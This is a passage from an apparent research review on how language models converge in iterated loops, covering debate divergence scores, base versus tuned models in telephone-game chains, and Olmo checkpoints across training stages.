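S = average squared distance to the nearest other model's endings / spread of the model's own endings

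Every model scored above 1, which Ko and Geiping take as a sign of separate regions, but the score is always above 1, even when the regions overlap completely. This is because the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2. The scores of 1.50 for Nemotron and 1.55 for Grok are therefore no evidence of separation, while Gemini Flash's 4.08 is more persuasive.

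The repeated runs provide better support. Debates with different random seeds ended in similar regions, and the models still diverged when they had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku changed little and shifted its partners towards its own patterns, such as commenting on the discussion, whereas GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

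### What is known about base models

Nearly all of these loops ran on tuned models, so they cannot show whether tuning causes the convergence. The main exception is a small part of the telephone-game study, in which Perez and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. Both versions had attractors, but those of the tuned models lay at shorter and more difficult texts. Tuning barely moved the attractors for toxicity and positivity. It seemed to strengthen the attraction for toxicity and weaken it for difficulty.

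Perez and colleagues suggest that careful selection of the pretraining data had already made the base models mild. The explanation may simply be that most writing isn't abusive, so a chain that lost track of its starting text would usually score near zero for toxicity. The difference in length may have more to do with following instructions, since a base model that reads "Just output your new text, nothing else" can finish the text and carry on writing. This comparison shows that loops can converge without tuning, but two pairs are too few to show much about how tuning changes them.

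A pilot study on LessWrong, *minimal prompt induction of self talk in base llms*, fed the output of Llama 3 8B back to it. The base model produced unstructured repetition, while the tuned model took on roles such as an assistant. According to the post, stray text from the program's interface contaminated the runs that compared the two, so they are weak evidence.

Findings about single answers suggest opposite predictions about which models' loops settle sooner. Tuned models give less varied answers and are more confident on their own text, so their loops should settle sooner. But base models are more prone to repeat text in their prompt, as they did with the short false sentences in Pandere and colleagues' test. Each repetition in a loop makes the next one more likely, which suggests that base models' loops should settle sooner instead.

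How varied a model's single answers are may not predict how it behaves in a loop at all. The Alignment Forum post also tested Olmo at different stages of training. At a late checkpoint of supervised fine-tuning, all five conversations became exact two-step cycles of empty assistant phrases. After DPO, the conversations included programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot kept advancing, even though Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO made the Instruct model's separate answers to one prompt less varied. By step 2,300 of reinforcement learning, four of the five conversations became sparse, meditative exchanges. Five conversations per checkpoint are too few to establish a trend.

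The post was meant to test whether a model in a long conversation with itself reverts to the behaviour of its base model, but it included no base checkpoint. Researchers could add one, with prompts that suit it, and run the same starting texts through every Olmo checkpoint. They could then measure how each property of the text changes in a single step and check whether those changes predict the text's properties after fifty steps.
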